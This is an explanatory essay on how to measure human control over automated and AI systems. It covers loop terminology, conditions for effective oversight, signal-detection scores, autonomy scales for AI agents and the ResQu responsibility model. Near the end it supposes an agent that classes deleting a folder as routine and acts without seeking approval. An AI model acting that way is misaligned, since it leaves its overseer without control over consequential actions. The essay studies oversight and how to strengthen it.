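# Measuring human control over automated systems and the competence needed to exercise it

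## What does it mean to control an automated decision?

A person controls an automated system when they can change what it does or decides and know enough to tell when a change is needed. Hospitals, welfare offices, insurers, armies and software companies run systems that produce decisions faster than people could, and many of them keep a person in the process who can step in. Laws and company policies rely heavily on that person. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that a poorly designed arrangement can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it. Telling real control from this illusion is a measurement problem that first requires a few concepts.

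A hospital might use an AI tool that reads CT scans of the head and flags those that seem to show bleeding in the brain. A radiologist opens each flagged scan and either confirms the flag, which moves the patient to the front of the queue, or rejects it, which returns the scan to the ordinary pile. The radiologist is the overseer, the person whose job is to monitor the system and intervene. Rejecting a flag is an override, an intervention that replaces or rejects a single output. She can also intervene in other ways, such as switching the tool off for the night.

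The tool can flag a healthy brain or miss a bleed. A radiologist who looks only at flagged scans can catch the false flags but has no control over the missed bleeds, however skilled she is.

### In, on and out of the loop

The common terms for such arrangements describe the person's place in the system's cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report against autonomous weapons, used them to classify robotic weapons. With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only on a person's command. With a human on the loop, it picks targets and fires by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it picks targets and fires with no human input.

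The hospital could run its tool in any of these ways. In the loop, the radiologist must confirm the flag before anything happens to the patient. On the loop, the radiologist watches the list and can call off pages that the tool sends directly to the treatment team. Out of the loop, the tool pages the team and nobody checks. The practical difference between the first two is that if the radiologist doesn't act, an in-the-loop tool does nothing further, while an on-the-loop tool still pages the team.

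The labels are a poor guide to how much control the person has. Human Rights Watch counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because supervision was so limited that the operator was effectively absent. Supervision can be nearly as limited in simpler weapons. The operator of one gun system that shoots down incoming rockets, which the report classed as automatic rather than fully autonomous, has about half a second to veto a shot. People in the loop can have just as little control. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) describes workers whose whole job is to approve decisions a computer has already made, and calls this a "veneer" of human oversight. The phrase "human in the loop" covers so many set-ups that Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) distinguished them, starting with trivial ones, by using the oracle machine from computability theory, an abstract computer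 that can put questions to an outside source.

### Control and oversight

Regulators use "control" and "oversight" almost interchangeably, but Manheim and Homewood distinguish them. In their account, control happens before or during operation, at the technical or working level, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens after the fact, or at the level of policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, repair them or give people reasons to avoid the next one. The radiologist exercises control when she confirms a flag before anyone treats the patient, and so do the engineers who program the tool to refuse children's scans. A monthly audit of past flags is oversight, as is the hospital board's decision to keep or drop the tool. Even an excellent audit may do nothing for tonight's patient, and it prevents harm only if it leads to some act of control.

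Whether a person is part of a system's control or provides oversight depends on how one draws the system, as they admit. Their example is an automated factory line with a human quality inspector at the end. If the system includes the inspector, it has a human in the loop and the inspector is part of its control. If the system is only the machine, the same person doing the same work provides oversight. They leave the choice to management but insist that it affects how people run the factory.

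The distinction between human oversight and human control is useful for measuring what a person can do. Human oversight is the assigned work of monitoring a system and intervening to reduce its risks, while human control is an ability. A radiologist, for example, can be assigned to oversee a system without being able to control it. Meaningful human control is a stricter notion, which also requires that the system respond to human reasons and that its behaviour be traceable to someone who understands the system and their responsibility for it.

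### What an overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the premise that oversight exists to mitigate risk. They name four conditions that an effective overseer must meet all at once: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The radiologist can lose any one of them and keep the rest. Similar failures have occurred in public scandals, several of which appear in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS).

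Causal power is the power to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Suppose the radiologist's reject button works on her screen, but the tool has already paged the treatment team and nobody passes the rejection on. She is alert, knows the flag is wrong and wants to stop it, but she can't. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option, and distinguish it from a real option that is merely unattractive, like halting a whole production line for fun. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

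If the button worked but the radiologist saw only a flag and a probability, without the images, she would lack epistemic access, which means sufficient knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and which action would help. She would also lack it if she had the images but did not know that the tool tends to mistake calcium deposits for blood. Her knowledge need not be perfect, only good enough for the job. Judges in the Basque Country reportedly did not know enough about a tool that scores the risk of severe partner violence. They often lacked the training to interpret its scores, and sometimes followed them uncritically.

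Self-control, in this scheme, is being able to choose any available course of action and follow through. Exhaustion or the job itself can remove it. Sterz and colleagues imagine a person overseeing a fleet of driverless cars, work so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. The radiologist on her hundred-and-fiftieth flag at four in the morning is in a similar position. Even short periods of checking can be discouraging. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts 20 minutes to check an AI's grades on 82 student answers, and many went through every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. The conditions are harder to separate in a real accident than in theory. The EDPS cites the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its safety driver was watching a television show on a phone, but somebody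 who chooses to watch television may have lacked the intention to do the job rather than the self-control.

A radiologist who is rested, informed and able to stop the flag may still confirm it without looking because her department counts flags cleared per hour. Her intentions then no longer fit her role. Something similar happened in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax data against welfare claims between 2016 and 2019. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing debt notices before these went out, but many passed them through without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume. Bad intentions can also produce too many interventions, so frequent intervention does not prove that an overseer is good. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees university admissions and overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

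On this account, a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. A hospital that withholds the images therefore cannot fairly blame the radiologist for the false flags she lets through. But the account leaves words like "sufficient" and "fitting" open on purpose, because the right amount depends on the setting, and it does not specify how much is enough in any given one. A hospital can use the four conditions to find where its arrangement is weak, but cannot derive a number from them.

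### Control, competence and cost

People often run together how much control a person has, the competence that control requires, and what it costs to use.

Competence is the knowledge and skill to detect a specified kind of error and respond to it correctly. The radiologist keeps her competence when she changes hospitals, but her control depends on the screen, the button and the rules she finds there. If the new hospital shows her only probabilities, she has little control even though she is just as competent. A first-year trainee with her old screen and authority has control but little competence. Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition because a competent person is roughly one who knows what to do and can do it, which their conditions already cover. They still doubt that an overseer without the necessary competence could be effective.

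The cost of intervention is everything the person or the organisation loses or risks by stepping in, including effort, time, money, standing, legal exposure, and harm if the system was right. Suppose the radiologist can confirm a flag with one click, but must write a justification to reject it, and the rejection has her name on it if the patient turns out to be bleeding after all. She will probably reject fewer flags, even though her power and knowledge haven't changed. Sterz and colleagues similarly suggest, but did not test, that overseers who must file a report after each override may leave the output alone when they think they have no good explanation to offer.

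Poland's public employment service sorted job seekers by algorithm from 2014 to 2019, and advisers had formal authority to override the result. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged overrides and others prohibited them, because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. Advisers who were discouraged from overriding the algorithm could still do so at the risk of their manager's disapproval, but those who were prohibited had very little control in practice.

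The four conditions reflect such a burden only indirectly, as a weaker will to intervene, which can hide the reason people rarely intervene. A hospital that sees too few rejections could train its radiologists, improve their screens or shorten the form. If the form is the problem, spending on training or screens will be a waste of money.

### Telling a review from a formality

The EDPS defines oversight as meaningful when the person's involvement improves the decisions and is more than a procedural formality. But oversight that is only a formality leaves the same signatures. If one radiologist confirms 500 flags after studying the images and another confirms 500 by just clicking, the hospital has 500 signed confirmations from each.

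Sometimes the time spent on each decision is short enough to settle whether a person controlled it. Internal records of the American insurer Cigna, obtained by ProPublica, showed that its doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The system they used let them reject a claim without opening the patient's file. One medical director denied about 60,000 in a month. According to The Hospitalist, Cigna says the technology verifies coding on standard, low-cost procedures and speeds up payment to physicians, and it calls a lawsuit over the practice "highly questionable".

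Most records are more ambiguous than that. Claude Code, a programming tool made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its users for permission before it runs commands. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an Anthropic announcement that argues for dropping most of them. Anthropic takes the figure as a sign that review can become habit, which *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". The company may well be right, but it also grants that most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too.

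### Catch rate, false-alarm rate and d′

Telling the two reviewers apart requires knowing which outputs were wrong. A hospital could learn this from follow-up scans, or it could plant errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how well people work with AI, in which code inserts mistakes into an AI's draft before the candidate checks it. The analysis then uses signal detection theory, which *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies to oversight in general.

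The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer detects. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that she wrongly treats as errors. (The false alarms here are the radiologist's own. When the tool flags a healthy brain, that is a wrong output for her to catch.) Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "dee-prime", combines the two:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

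The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. 50% gives 0, 80% gives 0.84 and 10% gives −1.28. The underlying assumption is that every flag gives the radiologist some impression of wrongness, stronger on average for wrong flags than for correct ones, and that she rejects a flag when this impression passes her threshold. The impressions from wrong flags and from correct flags form two overlapping bell curves, and d′ is the distance between their peaks.

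Suppose the tool raises 500 flags, of which 100 are wrong. Radiologist A rejects 80 of the wrong flags and 40 of the 400 correct ones, so her d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. Two colleagues review the same flags.

| | Wrong flags rejected (of 100) | Correct flags rejected (of 400) | Override rate | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist A | 80 | 40 | 24% | 80% | 10% | 2.12 |
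| Radiologist B | 99 | 232 | 66% | 99% | 58% | 2.12 |
| Radiologist C | 24 | 96 | 24% | 24% | 24% | 0 |

A and C have the same override rate, the share of all outputs that the overseer overrides. But C is as likely to override a correct flag as a wrong one, which is no better than chance. B's two rates come from *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), where the overseers are language models and the numbers illustrate how to read such results. B has a high catch rate but distinguishes wrong flags from right ones no better than A does. She is just more willing to reject flags, and as a result 232 patients with real bleeds lose their place in the queue. Peh and colleagues point out that a test that scores only catches rewards suspicion, so they set true but surprising statements beside the planted errors.

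Since d′ does not distinguish A from B, the threshold needs to be judged separately. The best threshold depends on how common errors are and how serious each kind of mistake is. If both kinds are equally serious, even A should reject less often, according to the formula that Peh and colleagues give. With a stricter threshold for rejecting and the same ability to tell correct flags from wrong ones, she would accept about 34 wrong flags instead of 20 but reject only 17 correct ones instead of 40, making 51 mistakes instead of 60. Rejecting a real bleed is surely the worse mistake, so she should reject even less often than that.

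Where nothing better is available, Manheim and Homewood suggest a cruder figure, which multiplies coverage, detection and remediation. Including coverage is useful. If half of the tool's errors are missed bleeds that no radiologist reviews in time, a radiologist who catches 80% of the errors among the flagged scans catches only 40% of all the tool's errors. However, the figure doesn't account for correct outputs that the overseer wrongly rejects, so an overseer who rejected everything would get a perfect score for detection.

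Small samples are also a problem for d′. A radiologist who confirms all 500 flags without looking at a single scan has a catch rate and a false-alarm rate of zero, and z is infinite at zero. The usual correction, which Peh and colleagues adopt, adds 0.5 to each count of rejections and 1 to each total. If 100 of the flags are wrong and 400 are correct, this gives her a d′ of about 0.4, only because the two totals differ.

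## How much authority does the person have?

Catch rates and d′ are calculated from records of what an overseer did, and a hospital still deciding whether to buy a tool has no such records. But it can settle in advance which decisions the person may make and which the tool may make. Engineers have graded such divisions of authority since the 1970s, and researchers have drawn up several new scales in response to AI agents.

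### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviews how people remotely operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and how that work changes as a computer takes over more of it. The table shows the scale's ten levels applied to the brain-scan tool.

| Level | What the computer does | The brain-scan tool at this level |
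|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The radiologist reads every scan unaided |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The tool lists every priority a patient could have |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The tool cuts the list to two priorities |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The tool suggests "urgent", and she enters the priority herself |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The tool moves the patient up once she confirms |
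| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in a limited time | The tool pages the treatment team after two minutes unless she objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The tool pages the team at once and tells her |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | She learns of the page only if she looks it up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it | The tool tells her about some pages and not others |
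| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | The tool pages the team and takes no input from her |

The levels are ranked, but the steps between them are very uneven. Going from level 2 to 3 only shortens the list of options, while going from 5 to 6 changes what happens when the radiologist does nothing, which is the difference between being in the loop and being on it. MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, describes a shorter 1995 scale by Endsley and Kiris, in which the system does nothing, suggests, acts with the person's agreement, acts subject to a veto, or acts alone. It keeps the step from agreement to veto but drops the distinctions about whether the person is told afterwards.

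A single number also doesn't show which part of the work the computer does. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore graded four stages separately: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Each stage can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can be high on some stages and low on others. They wanted designers to choose the levels mainly by their effect on the performance of the people involved, then by the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a bad decision.

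In the version of the brain-scan tool where the radiologist must confirm each flag, acquiring information is almost fully automatic, because every head scan goes to the tool without anyone picking the images. Analysis is highly automated, but the radiologist repeats it by eye for the flagged scans. Choosing is at level 5. Acting is automatic for the queue, but people still have to treat the patient.

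Now suppose the hospital hides the images and shows her only a probability. Choosing stays at level 5, because the tool still waits for her click. But analysis is now fully automatic, and she has nothing to check it against. A single grade for the whole system would not show this change.

The grade can also differ between outputs of the same tool. When the tool finds no bleeding, it leaves the scan in the ordinary queue without seeking approval or notifying anyone, which is about level 8. A vendor's promise that a radiologist approves every decision would therefore be true only of the scans the tool flags, not of the bleeds it misses.

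### Roles for the user of an agent

AI agents are programs that use tools such as a web browser to carry out multi-step tasks, so one request can lead to hundreds of small decisions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades an agent by the role its design leaves to the user. Its example is a hypothetical agent whose model and tools stay fixed. At each level, the user asks the agent to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy since the release of ChatGPT.

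At L1 the user is an operator. She plans the research herself, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page when she wants it to. At L2 she is a collaborator, who edits the agent's plan, splits the work with it and can take over its part at any time. At L3 she is a consultant. The agent leads and asks for her advice, and she can pause it or request changes, but she may not be able to take over or edit its output directly. At L4 she is an approver, and the agent contacts her only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs her approval for something consequential. At L5 she is an observer with an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

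Because the agent is equally capable in all five versions, they argue that autonomy is a design decision. A very capable agent can stop for permission before every step, and a weak one can run unattended on easy work. They propose that an outside body test agents and issue certificates stating the highest level at which each may operate. A certificate would cover one combination of model, tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it after changes such as adding a tool that can modify a database. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's in-house agents by risk, already uses these levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

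Assigning an agent a level is harder than defining the levels. Inspecting the agent's code takes little effort but shows little about how it interacts with its user. Feng and colleagues instead outline an "assisted evaluation", in which a tester sets a pass mark and runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it passes, it is L5. Otherwise, the tester repeats the tasks while giving approvals, then advice, then more hands-on help, until the agent passes. The help it needed determines its level.

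This procedure fits their own argument badly. It finds the least help an agent needs to succeed, which depends heavily on the agent's capability. A weak agent built to run unattended would fail the early rounds and receive a low autonomy level, even though nobody would supervise it in use. Raising the pass mark could also lower an agent's level without any change to the agent.

Level numbers do not carry over from one scale to another either. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, distinguishes between scales that grade an agent's task performance, those that grade its role, and those that grade the user's role. On Morris and colleagues' scale, which grades the AI's role, level 3 is a collaboration between equals, while on Feng and colleagues' scale, which grades the user's role, the agent leads at level 3. "Consultant" is the AI's role at level 2 of Morris's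 scale but the user's role at level 3 of Feng's. Customers therefore learn very little from an advertised "level 3" unless the company names the scale.

### The Human Agency Scale

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, grade tasks by how much human involvement they call for. Their Human Agency Scale runs in the opposite direction from the autonomy levels, with the most human involvement at the top:

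- H1: the agent does the whole task alone.
- H2: the agent needs a little human input to do its best.
- H3: the agent and the person are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: the agent cannot complete the task successfully without human input.
- H5: the agent cannot function unless a person is involved throughout.

They stress that a higher level is not a better one, since some tasks suit full automation.

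Between January and May 2025, 1,500 workers in 104 occupations between them rated 844 computer-based tasks from H1 to H5. Before rating them, each worker described their job in a short recorded interview, confirmed that they knew the tasks, and considered factors such as how much each one depended on expertise or on dealing with people. Separately, 52 AI experts rated what level was feasible with the technology of the time, with at least two experts rating each task.

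H3 was the workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Workers and experts chose the same level for only 26.9% of tasks, compared with the 20% expected if they picked among the five levels at random. Workers chose more human involvement than the experts thought necessary on 47.5% of tasks, and less on about a quarter. The experts rated 16 occupations mostly H1, including computer programmers and travel agents, and only two mostly H5, mathematicians and aerospace engineers. Those ratings apply to the AI systems of early 2025, and Shao and colleagues expected them to change as AI improved.

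The experts didn't agree especially well on their grades. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is at chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.511. A common rule of thumb is to require at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions. The averages over many tasks may still be informative, but it would be unwise to reorganise a job based on the grade of one task.

The survey's wording is a bigger problem for measuring authority. The survey asked workers how much collaboration with an AI system a task would need to go well, but the study treats their answers as the level they want. A worker may well think an AI would need constant help with her invoices and wish it didn't. Workers who fear for their jobs also have a reason to say they are needed, as the study notes. And collaboration isn't the same as authority, because someone who answers an agent's questions all day is deeply involved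 but may decide nothing.

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, applied the scale, previously used in surveys, to 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot on Claude.ai from April and May 2026. Anthropic ran the analysis with Clio, a tool in which a language model labels each conversation and researchers see only grouped results. Of the conversations the model could grade, it put 72% at H4, 18.2% at H1 or H2, and the rest at H3 or H5. People left the most to the AI when they wanted a document produced. H1 and H2 made up 58.7% of conversations about creating slide decks, compared with 4.9% of those about personal medical guidance.

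The study concludes that people mostly lead and the AI assists. But the instructions to the model attached the label "human leads, AI assists" to the old definition of H4, under which the AI requires human input to succeed. Someone can supply essential input while hardly leading, as when she answers a chatbot's questions about her symptoms and then does whatever it advises.

There is also little evidence that the labels were right. To develop the instructions for each of their measures, the researchers labelled 10 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and compared their labels with those of the model Claude Haiku 4.5. Agreement was 56% at first, and the researchers rewrote the instructions until it reached 100% on the same conversations. Even a perfect score on ten new conversations would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 74%, because a model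 that accurate would label all ten correctly about 5% of the time (0.74 to the tenth power is roughly 0.05). Reusing the same conversations makes the evidence weaker still. A further run on 10,000 WildChat conversations tested whether the labels spread across the categories, not whether they were correct. Nobody could check the labels against the Claude.ai conversations, because Clio keeps those private.

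The data also leave out Anthropic's agentic products, such as Claude Code. A grade of human authority would matter most for these products, because an agent may already have acted on a bad answer that a chatbot user could usually ignore.

### What the person adds to the computation

Unlike these scales, the classification by Chiodo and colleagues directly tests whether a person's answer can change the result. They treat the automated part of an arrangement as a machine *T* that stops at certain points to send a question *w* to a human. They treat the human as a function *f* that returns the answer *f*(*w*), and the machine then continues from there.

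A query is "real" if different answers can send the machine down different branches, and those branches do not all have the same possible outputs. An emergency stop, which ends the process with no output, does not make a query real. Counting the real queries gives three kinds of arrangement:

| Arrangement | Real queries | Term in computability theory | A route planner of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
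| Trivial monitoring | None | Total function | Shows one route, which the driver accepts or rejects |
| Endpoint action | One, whose answer is the output | Many-one reduction | Shows several routes, from which the driver picks |
| Involved interaction | More than one, possibly without limit | Turing reduction | Works out the trip with the driver, from the destination to the number of stops |

"Trivial" here describes the computation. Stopping a bad process can be a crucial safety job, as Chiodo and colleagues point out.

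The classification does not follow the level numbers. Levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale are both trivial monitoring if the person can only allow or block a suggestion, even though silence means "no" at level 5 and "yes" at level 6. An L4 agent, one step below full autonomy, can involve more of a person's judgement than that. In Feng and colleagues' example, the approver who rejects the proposed report format gets others to choose from, so her answer changes the report. An agent could also score highly on a scale of involvement by asking its user twenty questions and discarding the answers, but under this classification it has made no real queries.

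It has trouble accounting for practical limits on what people can do. Twenty yes-or-no questions about a route can carry the same information as one choice from a list of 2²⁰ (about a million) routes. In computational terms, that one choice could replace the questions, but no driver could read the list. The result also depends on what counts as an output. If a radiologist's rejection of a brain-scan flag counts as no output, she is a trivial monitor. If placing the scan in the ordinary pile counts as an output too, her click chooses between two outputs and is an endpoint action, even though her work is the same.

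Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction. Each real query shows the person something of what the machine is doing, which breaks one large black box into several smaller ones but also makes responsibility for the result harder to assign. They concede that this type is difficult to identify in practice. Doing so requires showing that the machine doesn't ignore or even invert the person's answers, and that no simpler arrangement would do the same job. Examples cannot establish the second point, which takes a deep analysis of the process.

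### Assigned role and actual control

The main objection to all these ways of grading an arrangement is that they record a person's assigned role but not how much control she exercises. The careful radiologist and the one who just clicks are both at level 5. The formal version has the same gap because whether a query is real depends on the machine *T*, so a human who answers "yes" to everything doesn't change the classification. The scales also omit how much effort it takes to step in, which Herrmann's levels of intervention effort grade, and how much the person adds to the outcome. According to the ResQu model, she can add little even when she has the final say.

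Feng and colleagues recognize part of the problem, listing "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open question for L4. They also compare an L5 agent that can earn money by itself with an L4 agent that needs one simple approval to do so. The two carry similar risks if users give that approval readily. Such doubts predate AI agents. In an exchange with the human factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models of automation levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, leaving a frustrating gap between the models' predictions and what people observe.

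A hospital can know a person's role before it switches the tool on, but not how the person will behave in it. Behaviour can vary a great deal within one role. In the Claude.ai study, Shao and colleagues separately classified what users did with the chatbot's output. Users substantially reworked it in 46% of conversations about tasks with no lasting consequences, in 60% of those about consequential tasks, and in only 52% where the stakes were highest. The researchers worry that the drop at the highest stakes could weaken oversight where it matters most. Nobody could have predicted this pattern from the chatbot's design, but the data that reveal it exist only after people have relied on the answers.

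A role also limits what even the best overseer can do. An observer with only an off-switch cannot correct one wrong sentence in a report, however alert she is. A level mostly describes causal power, which is one of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions. A hospital can therefore reject an arrangement that gives the radiologist too little causal power before seeing how she performs.

Some experimental evidence suggests that the assigned level also affects performance. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), people worked on a simulated control task while a computer took over different parts of it. When the computer chose among the options, people had less work and understood the situation better, but results improved only slightly. When person and computer drew up the options jointly, results were significantly worse than when either did it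 alone. This is a problem for the Human Agency Scale, which defines H3 as a partnership that does better than either would alone. It is also a reason not to assume that more exchange between person and machine is always better.

The user's role isn't always settled in advance. An L4 agent has to recognise which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval, and Feng and colleagues doubt that it can do so reliably. If it classes deleting a folder as routine and goes ahead without asking, the user is only an observer of that action, although L4 makes her an approver. A buyer would have to test which actions the agent submits for her approval before relying on the L4 label.

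## How much of the outcome depends on the person?

A radiologist can have the final say over every scan and still change almost nothing if she nearly always follows the tool's suggestion. Douer and Meyer (2018) quantify her contribution in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. Their model, published in its final form in 2020, computes the human share of the outcome, which is the part of the variation in outcomes that the automation's output does not explain. They call this share causal responsibility and distinguish it from role responsibility, the duties that an organisation assigns to her.

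### Entropy and the human share

The model relies on entropy, a measure of how uncertain a result is before anyone sees it. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has only 0.47 bits, since anyone who guesses heads will usually be right, and a coin with two heads has none. For a result Z that takes each possible value z with probability p(z), the formula is

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

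Let Y be the tool's output (flag or clear) and Z the action that follows (urgent or ordinary queue). The conditional entropy H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty about the queue that remains for someone who already knows the tool's output. The human share is

H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

It is 0 if the tool's output determines where every scan goes, and 1 if the output gives no information about where any scan goes. In a more complex system, Y also includes the automation's measurements and its analysis of them.

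Suppose the radiologist now reads every scan, flagged or not. The tool flags half of them, and she follows it 90% of the time, whether it flags a scan or clears it. Half of the scans still go to the urgent queue, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Someone who knows the tool's output can predict with 90% confidence whether a scan goes to that queue, which leaves 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.47 bits of uncertainty. Her share is therefore 0.47.

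| How often she follows the tool | Human share |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 0% | 0 |

Her share is 0.47 even though she overrides only one case in ten, because entropy rises steeply as soon as a result stops being certain. The share depends on how often overrides happen, but not on what is at stake. In the same set-up, an overseer who overrides one output in 10,000, and prevents a disaster each time, has a share of about 0.0015.

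### The coin-toss objection

A radiologist who ignores the scan and the tool and decides by tossing a coin will agree with the tool 50% of the time. Her share is 1, the maximum. The model assumes that no noise arises elsewhere in the system, so it attributes to the person all variation that the automation's output doesn't explain, including pure chance. A high share shows that she influences the outcome, but not that her judgement is good.

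Radiologists A and C illustrate the same problem. Each rejected 120 of the tool's 500 flags. If those flags came from 5,000 scans, and the other 4,500 went to the ordinary queue unread, both have a share of about 0.20, even though only A could tell wrong flags from right ones.

In the bottom row of the table, a radiologist who always does the opposite of what the tool suggests has a share of 0, even though she changes the queue for every scan. Her behaviour adds no uncertainty, because anyone who knows the tool's output can predict what she will do.

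The formula also counts agreement as the automation's contribution. If a careful radiologist studies every scan and reaches the tool's conclusion each time, her share is 0, the same as if she had just clicked. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) proposes a measure for generated content that credits the person instead. It divides the information shared by the person's input and the output by the total information in the output. Because the radiologist's click determines which queue a scan joins, a ratio of this kind would give her a share of 1, however rarely she overrides the tool. Her measured contribution can therefore be nothing or everything, depending on whether she or the tool gets credit for agreement.

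### What the model assumes and predicts

Computing a share from records requires knowing how often each combination of output and action occurs, and those frequencies must be stable over time (stationarity). The model also requires ergodicity, which roughly means that one long record is representative of the system's behaviour. Stationarity fails when a radiologist is still learning how the tool behaves or is tired at the end of a night shift. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the share at intervals to see whether it settles, and checking how much it changes when the inputs change.

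Predicting a share before anyone has used the system requires further assumptions. Douer and Meyer apply the model to a simplified autonomous weapon that classifies each object as a target or not, while an operator decides whether to engage. They assume that the operator is rational, knows how accurate the automation is, and has information of her own that is independent of the automation's. At first they also assume that she and the designers agree on how bad each kind of mistake is. Such an operator needs less evidence of her own to engage when the automation reports a target than when it doesn't. The more accurate the automation is, the further apart these two thresholds are and the less often her own impression changes the decision.

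The human share of the outcome depends most on the ratio between the automation's d′, its ability to tell targets from other objects, and the operator's. In calculations where one object in five is a target, the human share falls below 20% when the automation's d′ is more than double the operator's, and is close to 0% when it is more than triple. When the operator's d′ is more than triple the automation's, the share is close to 100%. When the two are equal, the share is 40–60% if both are accurate and 60–80% if both are poor, because poor automation gives the operator little reason to change her mind.

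The operator's share can rise again if her priorities differ from those built into the automation. If the automation's d′ is three times hers but their thresholds differ by a factor of more than ten, her share is 40–50% instead of under 10%. For example, a weapon whose designers mainly feared missing a target would flag many objects that she would want to spare, so she would learn less from its flags.

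Douer and Meyer conclude that simple demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile", because a person working with much better automation will contribute little. The maths supports this only as a claim about how often a rational person would depart from the automation's advice. But human control is an ability, and an operator still has that ability even if she never has a good reason to use her veto. Her share of the outcome can be near 0 whether she has full power to change it or her veto button is disconnected.

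Saad and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, dropped the assumption of stationarity. In their model, automation has to be very accurate to influence people much, and even then it is unlikely to influence people who are very accurate themselves. They describe a "Responsibility Cliff", where a change in a person's detection ability, for instance through fatigue, sharply alters both the automation's influence and the person's responsibility. A hospital that measures a person's share of responsibility at noon may therefore get a poor estimate for the night shift.

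### The same score in the loop and on it

In the weapon example, an in-the-loop operator must authorise an attack before it can happen, while an on-the-loop operator must abort an attack to prevent it. Both have the same information and can impose either result, so Douer and Meyer use the same model for both and get the same human share. They take this as a sign that the two designs do not always differ as much as people think.

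The equality depends on the person always being there to respond. Suppose a radiologist approves everything the tool suggests but is away from her desk for a random 10% of scans. If she is on the loop, the tool acts without her while she is away, and her share is 0. If she is in the loop, flags raised while she is away are not acted on. Her absences then make the outcome harder to predict from the tool's output, which raises her share to about 0.24 even though she approves every suggestion she sees.

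*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) bases its definitions on what happens without the person. The definitions therefore capture a difference that the human share can miss, but they do not measure how much the person contributes.

How much people contribute to the outcome can also depend on how the automation's role is presented to them. Saad and Meyer (2025), in *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making*, varied this presentation in a detection experiment with 400 participants. Participants tended to contribute less when they supervised automation that made the decisions than when the automation advised them. After Saad and Meyer adapted the model to include this context, its predictions generally matched what people did. Two designs with the same calculated human share can therefore differ in how much people actually contribute.

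### Predicted, measured and felt

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the predictions with behaviour in two laboratory experiments at Tel Aviv University. Students acted as quality inspectors in a factory. Each item appeared on a screen as a rectangle, and they decided whether it was intact or defective, knowing that defective items tended to be longer. A red or green square showed the output of an imperfect classification system. Participants earned one point for each correct decision and lost one for rejecting an intact item or two for accepting a defective one.

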